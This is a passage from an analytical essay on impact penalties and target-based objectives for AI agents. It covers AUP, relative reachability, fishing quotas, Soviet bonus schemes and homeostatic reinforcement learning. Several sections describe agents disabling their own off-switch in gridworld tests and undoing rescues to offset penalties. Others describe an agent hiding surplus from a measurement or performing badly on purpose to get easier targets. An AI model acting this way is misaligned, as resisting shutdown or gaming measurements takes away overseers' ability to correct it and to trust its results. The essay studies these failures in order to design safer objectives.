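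Two well-known measures of d compare what the agent could still achieve in each case. The target is therefore the level of ability the agent would have had if it had done nothing. As in other safety proposals that use targets, the designer has to decide whether to penalise the agent for exceeding the target.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, covers every state the world could be in. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and falls with each step needed to get there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average, over all states, of

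max(0, reachability after doing nothing − reachability after acting).

This is a shortfall penalty, since it counts only losses.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random reward functions. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(a), the total reward it could collect by taking action a and then pursuing only that goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), adds up

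|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

over the goals. This is a symmetric absolute penalty, because a gain in ability costs as much as an equal loss.

Suppose a warehouse robot could move a shelf, and its auxiliary goals are to reach a crate, a charger and a door. The table shows its ability to reach each one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After moving the shelf | Loss | Gain |
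|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the crate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reach the charger | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reach the door | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The average penalty is 0.3/3 = 0.10 if only losses count, and 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 if gains count too. Turner and colleagues divide the total change by the total ability after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Here that gives 0.5/2.0 = 0.25, which they multiply by a weight λ.

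In both measures, the easier route to the charger does not offset the harder route to the crate. The measures differ most when an action makes some things easier to reach and nothing harder. If moving the shelf did not change how easy the crate was to reach, the losses-only penalty would be zero and the symmetric penalty would be 0.07.

### The do-nothing baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Both measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

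Comparing with a world where the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a difference from that world at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, which researchers call offsetting.

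Turner and colleagues instead use a stepwise baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing in place of its latest action. The agent is then penalised once for rescuing the vase, and not for leaving it alone afterwards. Some effects take time, so the agent also has to simulate several idle steps after each alternative. Otherwise it could put a vase on the belt without penalty, since the vase would still be intact one step later.

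Penalising gains can make offsetting worse. Krakovna and colleagues tested versions of relative reachability that ignored the number of steps needed to reach a state. Even without the stepwise baseline, an agent penalised only for losses left the rescued vase alone, because the rescue had put no state out of reach. An agent also penalised for gains put the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, both agents passed the sushi and vase tests and a third, in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

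*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses inaction as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of good performance. Inaction can be disastrous. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car on a winding road will crash if the driving agent does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it has to be written for that task.

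### Removing the penalty on gains

Turner and colleagues compared versions of their method in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling the agent's own off-switch.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt.
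- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | What it counts | Baseline | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Gains and losses | Stepwise, with look-ahead | None |
| AUP, decreases only | Losses | Stepwise, with look-ahead | Correction |
| AUP, model-free | Gains and losses | Stepwise, without look-ahead | Correction |
| AUP, inaction | Gains and losses | Never having acted | Offset |
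| AUP, starting state | Gains and losses | Starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Losses | Never having acted | Correction, Offset |
| None | – | – | Options, Damage, Correction |

The decreases-only version is the most direct test of symmetry, because it differs from full AUP only in ignoring gains. It protected the crate and the person just as well as full AUP, and failed only the off-switch test. The other failures come mostly from the baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

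The agents normally had 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the Options world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that many goals depend on the same abilities, so protecting arbitrary goals also tends to protect the one the designer failed to specify. But these worlds are tiny, and each version either passed or failed, so the table can't show small differences in safety.

### The off-switch argument

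In Correction, the agent is shut down unless it disables the off-switch within the first two steps. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises its ability to achieve almost every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing. A losses-only penalty doesn't count this increase, but a symmetric one gives it a large penalty.

How far the penalty looks ahead matters as much as whether it is symmetric. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With Turner and colleagues' usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points, so comparing it with shutdown gives a penalty of about 250. The model-free version compares disabling the switch now with idling for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. In the second case, the agent would disable the switch on the next step,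 so that option is worth 249 points and the penalty is only 1.

Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't fix this. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1, and then it never finished a task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, but it also ended the episode, which removed all ability to achieve the auxiliary goals and so incurred a penalty of λ.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test using a baseline in which the agent had never acted. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains did not. With the starting state as the baseline, every version left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. That conflicts with Turner and colleagues' table, in which starting-state AUP failed, so implementation details evidently matter.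 Penalising gains also gave no advantage in another gridworld, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place but didn't end the episode.

Penalising gains therefore discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch in some settings, if the baseline includes the shutdown and the comparison extends far enough into the future. Even then, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, because the two are added together.

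*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the off switch its own term in the agent's objective. The objective has five terms, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The task reward is bounded, and the weights are far enough apart that it can never make up for overriding the human, much like the preemptive weights in goal programming. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game always waits for the human's decision. The proof depends on the terms being right, although he also bounds the chance of failure when the agent learns them with small errors.

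His low-impact term and the term for the switch are both forms of AUP that count gains and losses alike. The switch term deducts the absolute change in the probability that the switch works, so it would penalise repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one. Penalising only decreases in that probability would protect a working switch without discouraging repairs.

### Harmless and useful gains

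Turner and colleagues concede that nobody minds an agent becoming better at the goal its designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline with look-ahead, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. If gains are penalised too, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would have fallen if the agent had done nothing.

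Lindner and colleagues trace the wider problem to measuring the size of a change without considering how good or bad it is. If a chemical plant's controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste, it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

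One reply is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value and give the important ones more weight. Lindner and colleagues agree that AUP allows this, but choosing those goals brings back the difficulty of specifying a reward, which AUP was meant to reduce.

Another option is to penalise gains, but less than losses. If gains have half the weight of losses, the penalty for moving the shelf is (0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.13. Avoiding shutdown raises almost every ability, so even a small weight on gains might penalise it heavily while adding little penalty to ordinary improvements. This is a guess, because the gridworld tests compared only zero weight with full weight.

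A separate term for the off-switch, like Nayebi's, also weakens the case for counting gains in the impact penalty. To avoid counting the same harm twice, the impact penalty should then cover only harms that the separate term misses. Those harms might still include some gains, such as a robot taking control of more machinery than its task needs.

A penalty that counts only losses can still block useful changes. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built gridworlds from a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child inside. Their penalty counts only losses, measured against the stepwise baseline. In a world with an empty vat on the shortest route to the goal, it raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8 to 99.5 per cent. When a person was trapped in the vat, agents without the penalty freed them 98.7 per cent of the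 time by smashing the vat to take the shortcut. The penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3 per cent. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8 per cent.

That reward was necessary because the AUP penalty measures the agent's own abilities. Harm to a person affects the penalty only if it also changes what the agent could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of AUP and instead puts a limit on harm to others ahead of the agent's own objective.

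### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward. The first agents trained on these tests did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

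In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used PPO to train agents with and without AUP on four of these tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, derived from a network trained to compress images of the game.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without it | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
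| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These results show that AUP can work outside tiny gridworlds, but the study didn't test a version that penalised only losses, so it can't show whether AUP should penalise gains too. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP left just over half of the side effects, and agents in the main comparison were tested in the same worlds they were trained in. Unexpectedly, AUP worked less well with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one.

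Turner and colleagues also had to set the penalty's weight carefully, and they raised it gradually to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reports less success in SafeLife. It doesn't name its measure of side effects, so it is evidence about tuning such penalties in general. In pattern building, every penalty weight gave a worse combined score for reward and safety than doing nothing. In pattern removal, changing the weight made little difference while it was small, but above about 0.35 the reward collapsed, and side effects fell only once it had. In a navigation task, the agent didn't learn to avoid fragile patterns reliably at any weight.

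Lindner and colleagues had warned about this kind of abrupt change. A designer might start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent begins to work, but a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

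## When the target is wrong or the agent works around it

A well-shaped penalty still depends on the target being right and on the agent having no easier way to lower the penalty than doing the job. Otherwise, a two-sided or ceiling penalty can fail in ways that an open-ended objective does not, because an open-ended objective has no target that could be wrong, and so no surplus above it for the agent to hide.

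### A target set too low

Suppose a customer needs 12 litres, but a clerk enters the order as 10. The pump can precisely deliver any amount up to 20 litres. If the customer has a small tank, each litre up to 12 is worth 1 point and each litre beyond 12 does 1 point of damage. If the customer has a large tank and can use everything in it, every litre is worth 1 point.

| Objective | Fill chosen | Value if it peaks at 12 litres | Value if it keeps rising |
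|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric penalty around 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortfall penalty below 10 | Anything from 10 to 20 | 4 to 12 | 10 to 20 |
| Open-ended objective | 20 | 4 | 20 |

Under the symmetric penalty, the customer with the small tank loses 2 points and the one with the large tank loses 10. The penalty also makes the pump resist correction. If an attendant tops the tank up to 12 litres, the pump loses 2 points, and a pump that can run in reverse will take the extra litres back out.

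The shortfall penalty permits the right fill but gives the agent no reason to choose it. If the fills vary with a standard deviation of 1 litre, and the reward deducts 3 points for each missing litre and 0.03 for each litre poured, the agent does best by adding a safety margin and aiming for 12.3 litres. This nearly cancels the clerk's mistake, but only by luck, since the same margin would waste 2.3 litres on a customer who needed 10.

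If the clerk enters 14 instead, the symmetric penalty leads to a fill of 14, the shortfall penalty to 14 or more, and the open-ended objective again to 20. For the customer with the small tank, the symmetric penalty is now the safest of the three. Penalising overshoot therefore does damage when the target is too low but limits damage when the target is too high.

A designer who is unsure of the target can treat that uncertainty like noise in the output. Suppose the best estimate of the customer's need is 10 litres, with a standard deviation of 2, and that a missing litre does three times as much harm as a surplus one. Under the newsvendor rule, the best fill is 10 + 0.674 × 2 = 11.3 litres. If the fills also vary with a standard deviation of 1 litre, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and the best average fill is 11.5 litres. This works only if the designer estimates the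 uncertainty realistically. When the uncertainty is large and other terms of the objective already cover the harm of exceeding the target, it is simpler to drop the penalty for exceeding it, as the Federal Reserve did for employment in 2020.

### A sensor that reads 10 per cent high

Suppose the clerk enters 12 correctly, but the pump's meter reads 10 per cent high. The meter shows 12 litres when the true fill is 12/1.1 = 10.9 litres.

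| Objective | True fill | Value if it peaks at 12 litres | Value if it keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric penalty around 12 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Shortfall penalty below 12 | Anything from 10.9 to 20 | 4 to 12 | 10.9 to 20 |
| Open-ended objective | 20 | 4 | 20 |

Under the symmetric penalty, the pump gets a perfect score for a fill that is 1.1 litres short, so the reward does not reveal the error. The open-ended objective leads to the same fill as before because the faulty meter still gives higher readings for larger fills. The shortfall grows with the size of the order, reaching 9.1 litres on a 100-litre order, so dividing every reading by 1.1 would correct it, but adding 1.1 litres to every fill would not.

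A ceiling penalty is more vulnerable to a meter that reads low. If the reading is 10 per cent below the true amount, that amount can reach 13.3 litres before a 12-litre ceiling triggers the penalty.

Fishing fleets in the European Union may have this problem. Each coastal member state has ceilings on its fleet's capacity, including engine power, and the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) reports that every coastal state's fleet was under its ceilings in December 2024. But a study of 15 of those states, completed in 2019, measured engines in use and found that most of the vessels it checked exceeded their certified power. A fleet registered at 95 per cent of its power ceiling would exceed that ceiling if its true power were about 5 per cent higher than registered. The Commission does not say how large the excess was, so it is unknown whether each fleet is actually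 under its power ceiling.

The faulty meter gives the pump no advantage, but a vessel owner benefits from a low power figure, which makes the error harder to correct. The Commission notes that a certificate does not guarantee that an engine will stay within its certified power, so a single calibration is not enough. It has since worked with national experts on common guidance for certifying and checking engines, which the experts endorsed in March 2025. If an agent can influence its own sensor, its designer likewise needs an independent measurement, repeated at times the agent cannot predict.

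### Overshoots that cancel undershoots

A penalty can also fail because of the period it covers. Suppose two customers each order 10 litres and the pump delivers 6 to one and 14 to the other. A penalty on the average fill is

|(6 + 14)/2 − 10| = 0,

while a penalty on each fill, averaged over the two, is

(|6 − 10| + |14 − 10|)/2 = 4.

The penalty on the average overlooks errors and also creates an incentive to follow one error with another. Once the first customer has received 6 litres, the pump can get a perfect score only by giving the second one 14. If the designer penalises each fill separately, the best fill for the second customer is 10 litres, whatever the first received. Every error then adds to the total penalty, so a later error can't offset an earlier one.

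The same thing happens in safe reinforcement learning, where a policy must keep a safety score above a threshold c. Let V be the expected score of the policy used in a given episode. Many methods have a proven bound on the sum of c − V over all training episodes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) points out that this sum allows "error cancellations". If the threshold is 10 and the policies alternate between scores of 8 and 12, the sum returns to zero after every second episode, even though half the episodes used an unsafe policy.

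Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, instead add up

max(0, c − V),

which counts the unsafe episodes and gives no credit for the others. In the example, this sum rises by 2 every two episodes. They argue that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before.

Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training do tend to alternate in this way. The walking robot with a single multiplier, for example, moved too slowly and then too fast before it settled. The policies approach the right answer on average, but the latest one may keep oscillating around it.

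Müller and colleagues damp this cycle by adding a small reward for randomness in the policy and shrinking the multiplier slightly before each update. They prove that the total violation, counted without letting episodes that meet the constraint offset those that violate it, then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode approaches zero. Their method also showed this pattern in simple simulated problems, while versions without the damping did not. The proof applies to problems with a finite number of states, each with its own entry in a table, and does not cover neural network policies.

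Penalising every step can be too strict, however. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain its battery. A limit on each second's energy use would stop it from climbing quickly, even with plenty of charge left. The limit should apply to the total energy used over the flight, because that total determines whether the battery runs out.

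The designer can choose the period for other targets in the same way. Ten deliveries to ten customers need ten separate targets, but ten deliveries into one customer's tank need a single target for their total, because a later delivery that is too large can make up for an earlier one that was too small.

If a limit on a whole flight applies to the expected total, low totals on some flights can still offset high totals on others. Kitamura and colleagues' method is designed to satisfy its limit in every training episode, with high probability. It starts with a policy known to be safe and uses pessimistic estimates for any other policy until it has enough data. But the limit applies to a policy's average result over many flights. A policy that uses half the battery on nine flights and all of it on the tenth averages 55 per cent, so it would meet a limit of 60 per cent and still lose a drone.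 If a single flat battery is unacceptable, the designer should penalise the excess on each actual flight.

### Discarding the surplus

An agent that exceeds a ceiling can sometimes dispose of the surplus before anyone measures it. Let w⁺ be the penalty for each surplus unit and s the agent's loss from disposing of one, including any risk of punishment. The agent gains by disposing of the surplus whenever s is less than w⁺. Raising the penalty on overshoot can therefore lead to more disposal.

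Suppose the pump loses 1 point for each surplus litre in the tank at the end of the job and 0.2 points for each litre it drains onto the ground. If it has pumped 110 litres for a 100-litre order, it can drain the extra 10 litres, which reduces its loss from 10 points to 2, and the fill is scored as exact.

Fishing quotas create this incentive when they count the fish a boat lands instead of the fish it catches. A skipper with a quota of 10 tonnes can catch 12, throw 2 overboard and report 10, although many of the discarded fish die. The European Commission lists three motives for discarding:

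- **Avoiding an early stop.** Boats often catch several species together. If the quota for one of them runs out, the skipper has to stop fishing for the others too or throw that species back.
- **Keeping the most valuable fish.** Suppose a boat with a 10-tonne quota catches 10 tonnes of large fish worth €3 a kilogram and 5 tonnes of small fish worth €1. A landing of 10 tonnes in the same proportions would earn about €23,300, but 10 tonnes of large fish would earn €30,000.
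- **Saving the cost of handling and storage.** Low-value fish take up time and space on board.

The European Union responded with the landing obligation, which requires boats to bring all caught fish to shore, including unwanted or undersized ones (The Brussels Times, *EU fisheries policy falls short as fish stock recovery lags*, 2026). It has applied in full since 2019, with exemptions for some species that survive being thrown back and for small amounts of other catches. Where it applies, the quota covers what the boat catches.

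According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Regulation (EU) No 1380/2013* (2026), the rule brought no evident change in fishing behaviour, in how selectively boats fish or in what they catch. In its other report, the Commission says that discard rates have not changed since the obligation began.

The main difficulty is that the law now applies to the catch, but most inspections still miss discarding. Fishers are unlikely to throw fish overboard in front of an inspector, and a check in port cannot reveal what they discarded at sea. Aircraft crews cannot reliably identify the species or size of discarded fish. Officials therefore seldom impose penalties. If discarding 2 tonnes saves a skipper €4,000 and the chance of being caught is one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed €4 million to make discarding unprofitable on average.

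Weak inspection is probably only part of the explanation. An independent study for the Commission, completed in April 2025, also cited the large number of exemptions, poor data on the discards they allow, a lack of incentives to comply and little support from the industry.

To measure the catch at sea, new rules require cameras and other electronic monitoring by 10 January 2028 on vessels at least 18 metres long that officials consider at risk of breaking fishing rules. The Commission expects these vessels to make up a fairly small share of the fleet but a much larger share of landings. Trials in several countries support the use of cameras, but the requirement does not cover smaller boats or those considered low-risk.

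A designer can also reduce the reason for disposal. More selective nets catch fewer unwanted fish, and member states can swap quotas or move some quota between species and years so that a boat can land a surplus legally. Similarly, the pump could be allowed to return surplus litres to the supplier's tank for a small penalty. A more direct fix is to measure the litres that leave the nozzle instead of those left in the customer's tank.

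Hidden disposal can also make later targets wrong. Scientists estimate fish stocks from surveys and reported catches, and those estimates inform future quotas. The Commission says that misreported catches cause errors in estimates of how heavily people fish a stock, and larger errors in estimates of how many fish are left.

European fisheries policy has still done some good despite badly measured ceilings. The share of assessed stocks fished above the sustainable rate in the North-East Atlantic and nearby seas fell from 67.5 per cent in 2003 to 31 per cent in 2024, though misreporting makes those figures less certain. The Commission credits limits on fishing effort and better monitoring as well as quotas based on scientific advice.

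### Spending a budget before it expires

A government budget that expires at the end of the year acts as a target with a penalty on both sides. The agency may not spend more than it has, and it loses whatever it doesn't spend. In the last week, unspent money is worth nothing to the agency, so it gains by funding any project with even a small benefit.

Suppose an agency will lose its remaining $1 million unless it spends the money now on something worth $400,000 to the public. The purchase wastes $600,000, but the public gets $400,000 of benefit instead of none. If the agency could keep the money for a project worth $1.2 million next year, it would do better to wait.

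Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this prediction with data on purchases by the United States federal government. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for about 9 per cent of the year's spending, compared with just under 2 per cent if spending had been even. Information technology projects begun at year-end had substantially lower quality ratings than those begun at other times.

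The surge alone would not prove waste, because a careful agency might hold money back for emergencies and spend it on worthwhile projects once the danger has passed. The lower ratings make that explanation less convincing, because it doesn't explain why the late projects would be worse. However, the ratings cover only one kind of purchase, and agencies may leave harder projects until late in the year for other reasons.

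The exact-length reward for language models creates a similar incentive, since a model that finishes its reasoning early can raise its score by padding. In both cases, the problem comes from penalising a harmless undershoot, and the designer could remove that penalty while keeping the ceiling. For a budget, this would mean letting agencies carry unused money into the next year, and Liebman and Mahoney also analyse the gains from doing so. An agency will carry money over only if it trusts the government not to cut its next budget because of the leftover money.

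### Weitzman's account of the Soviet bonus scheme

A target can also lead people to hide how much they could achieve. In the Soviet Union, planners set an output target for each enterprise and paid a bonus that depended on meeting it. Managers knew better than planners what their factories could produce, so they had a reason to understate it. If the bonus is 0.2 points for each unit above the target, a manager who persuades planners to lower the target from 100 to 90 gains 2 points without producing more.

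Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, notes that planners could remove this temptation by dropping the target and paying for output alone. But they needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would produce, because other factories depended on its output. A shortage of some part could be disastrous, while an unexpected surplus was almost worthless.

A reform that began in 1971 made the enterprise choose its own target, in three stages:

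1. Planners announce a tentative plan, the bonus for meeting it and three coefficients, α, β and γ.
2. The enterprise reports the output it expects. Each unit above the tentative plan adds β to its planned bonus, and each unit below subtracts β.
3. After production, each unit above the reported figure adds α, and each unit below it subtracts γ.

Suppose the tentative plan is 100 units with a bonus of zero, the coefficients are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the factory can produce exactly 110.

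| Reported output | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 110 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +0.2 × 10 = +2 | 2 |
| 110 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 120 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | −0.5 × 10 = −5 | 1 |

The factory earns the most by reporting truthfully what it can deliver. Raising the report by one unit earns 0.3 instead of 0.2 if the factory can deliver that unit, but earns 0.3 and costs 0.5 if it can't. Truthful reporting is the best choice whenever α is less than β and β is less than γ. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 per cent below β and γ to be at least 30 per cent above it.

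If y is the actual output, the same bonus can be written as

0.3(y − 100) − 0.1 × (output above the report) − 0.2 × (output below the report).

The scheme therefore combines an open-ended reward for output with an asymmetric penalty for an inaccurate forecast. Producing more always raises the bonus, whatever the enterprise has reported, so the penalty makes the forecast more accurate without discouraging output, as two-sided penalties often do.

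When output is uncertain, Weitzman shows that the best report is the one the enterprise will meet or exceed with probability

(γ − β)/(γ − α).

With weights of 0.1 for reporting too little and 0.2 for reporting too much, the enterprise should report a level of output that it will reach two times in three (0.2/0.3). If output follows a bell curve with an average of 110 units and a standard deviation of 10, that level is about 105.7. This is the newsvendor rule applied to a forecast. A manager who dislikes risk will report less.

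Extra effort makes the forecast more reliable. Suppose the staff can make up a missing unit by working harder, and they dislike the extra work as much as losing 0.4 points of bonus. They will do the work, because falling short would reduce their bonus by 0.5 points. The 0.4 then replaces γ in the formula, the probability becomes one half, and the enterprise reports 110 and works harder to reach it when production is poor.

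Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortage. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these coefficients. He called the scheme a clever innovation in theory but said a final judgement had to wait for practical results.

### Why repeated play breaks the scheme

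Reporting truthfully pays best only if the report does not affect the next plan. Planners tended to use recent output as a starting point for future targets, so a good year could make later bonuses harder to earn, a problem known as the ratchet effect. The reformed scheme is open to it because each one-unit increase in the tentative plan lowers the bonus by 0.3 points.

Suppose the factory's capacity stays at 110 units, and planners use its output in the last year of one five-year plan as the tentative plan for every year of the next.

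| Choice in the last year of the old plan | Bonus that year | Tentative plan for the next five years | Bonus for producing 110 in each of those years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and produce 110 | 3 | 110 | 0 | 3 |
| Report and produce 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 15 |

The enterprise gives up 3 points and gains 15 by holding back for one year. It also has to produce less, because reporting 100 and then delivering 110 would reveal what the factory can do. The scheme rewards honest reporting within a year, but the enterprise still cares how planners will use an honest report.

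Weitzman acknowledged that the reform did not eliminate this problem, but he left it out of his formal analysis. He thought the reform made it much less acute, since planners intended to set each year's figures at the start of a five-year plan and not revise them. A manager two years into a plan would then have little reason to hold back, especially if planners paid most attention to the final year. But the example suggests that longer plans can concentrate the incentive to hold back in the year planners use as their baseline, because the resulting target lasts longer.

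Weitzman warns that if a target is so ambitious that the enterprise will miss it anyway, the enterprise may be tempted to fail badly, because the ratchet would then give it an easier target next time.

Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) later modelled the choice over many periods, with the enterprise weighing a higher reward now against more ambitious targets in future. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a two-period version in which the employer knows less about the firm's ability than the firm does and cannot observe the firm's effort. The employer sees the first period's cost or profit and then revises the payment scheme. All the contracts are short-term, so the employer makes no binding promise to ignore what it has learned.

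*The Ratchet Effect*, a later study of managers, shows that tests in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where none exists. A company may raise a manager's target after a good year because the business has improved, so the new target is no harder to reach than the old one. The study therefore proposes testing whether good past performance makes managers feel that their targets have become harder, and applies this test to nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019.

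One remedy is to set targets in advance and keep them even after a very good year, though a target fixed for a long time may become wrong as conditions change. Another is to base each enterprise's target on the results of similar enterprises, so that its own output has little influence on its future targets. This fails if the enterprises agree to hold back output or differ too much to compare.

Whether a learning agent has the same incentive depends on how much of the future its reward covers. LASER-D adjusts its length targets during training, but it scores each answer separately, so making a later target easier does not raise an answer's reward. A controller whose rewards are summed across several target changes could increase its total by performing badly just before each change. The designer can prevent this by ending the reward period before the target changes, or by setting new targets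 from data that the controller's actions do not affect.

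## Giving AI agents targets in place of quantities to maximise

Some researchers propose building whole AI agents around targets, so that they keep several quantities within a healthy range instead of maximising any of them. The idea is modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a living body holds its temperature, water and blood sugar near steady levels.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue that when a body gets too much of something it needs, the excess harms that same need. The score for such a need should therefore rise up to the target and fall beyond it, as under a two-sided penalty. For resources such as money, which an agent gathers as a means to something else, they favour a score that keeps rising with diminishing returns.

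Supporters hope that an agent with several targets would work on whichever one it is furthest from meeting, and stop once it has met them all. Whether it would do so depends on how the designer combines the targets and on what the agent does when it is unsure whether it has met them.

### A reward for reducing drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply a formula, which they developed to explain how animals learn. Let h₁ to h_N be the agent's current levels and h₁* to h_N* their targets. The agent's drive is

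D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose the pump looks after two tanks, with n = 4 and m = 2.

| State of the two tanks | Where the next litre goes | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 litres short | The tank that is 4 short | 18.4 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
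| 3 and 4 litres short | The tank that is 3 short | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 litres short and full | The tank that is 3 short | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Both full | Either tank | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The pump gets the most reward by filling the emptier tank first, and it loses a point by overfilling. When one tank has a large shortage, adding a litre to the other earns 1.9 points instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin chose constants with n > m > 1 partly to get this effect, because hungry animals lose interest in sex and animals short of calcium lose their appetite for phosphorus.

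Without discounting, this reward works like potential-based shaping, so its total depends only on the first and last drives. The agent could then stray far from its targets without penalty as long as it came back. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total over an endless run is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

so the agent earns the most by keeping its later drives low. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence in continuous time and suggest that it explains why animals discount future rewards.

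Suppose the drive starts at 4. One agent brings it to zero at once, while another lets it rise to 20 for two steps and then brings it to zero. Without discounting, both earn 4 points. With γ at 0.9, the first still earns 4 and the second only 0.2. With γ at 0.99, the second earns 3.6, so another reward term worth half a point could make the detour worthwhile. A designer using such a high discount factor can avoid this by penalising the drive itself at every step.

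The formula also limits what the agent can gain by staying switched on. The drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, the present drive. If shutdown ends the rewards, an agent whose needs are all met gains nothing by avoiding it. It may score higher by shutting down, because later disturbances could only lower its score. But if the designer keeps counting the drive after shutdown while the levels drift away from their targets, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

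### What happened when agents trained on it

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its target and could move one unit at a time. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents learned to turn back because each step outwards had reduced their reward, so they didn't need to experience an extreme to avoid it. An agent whose single actions have large effects would not have this protection.

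In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the same reward with four needs. The agent had a level for each need, which fell slowly unless it moved to places in a small simulated world that held the matching resource. By the end of training, the average level was slightly below the target for every target they tried.

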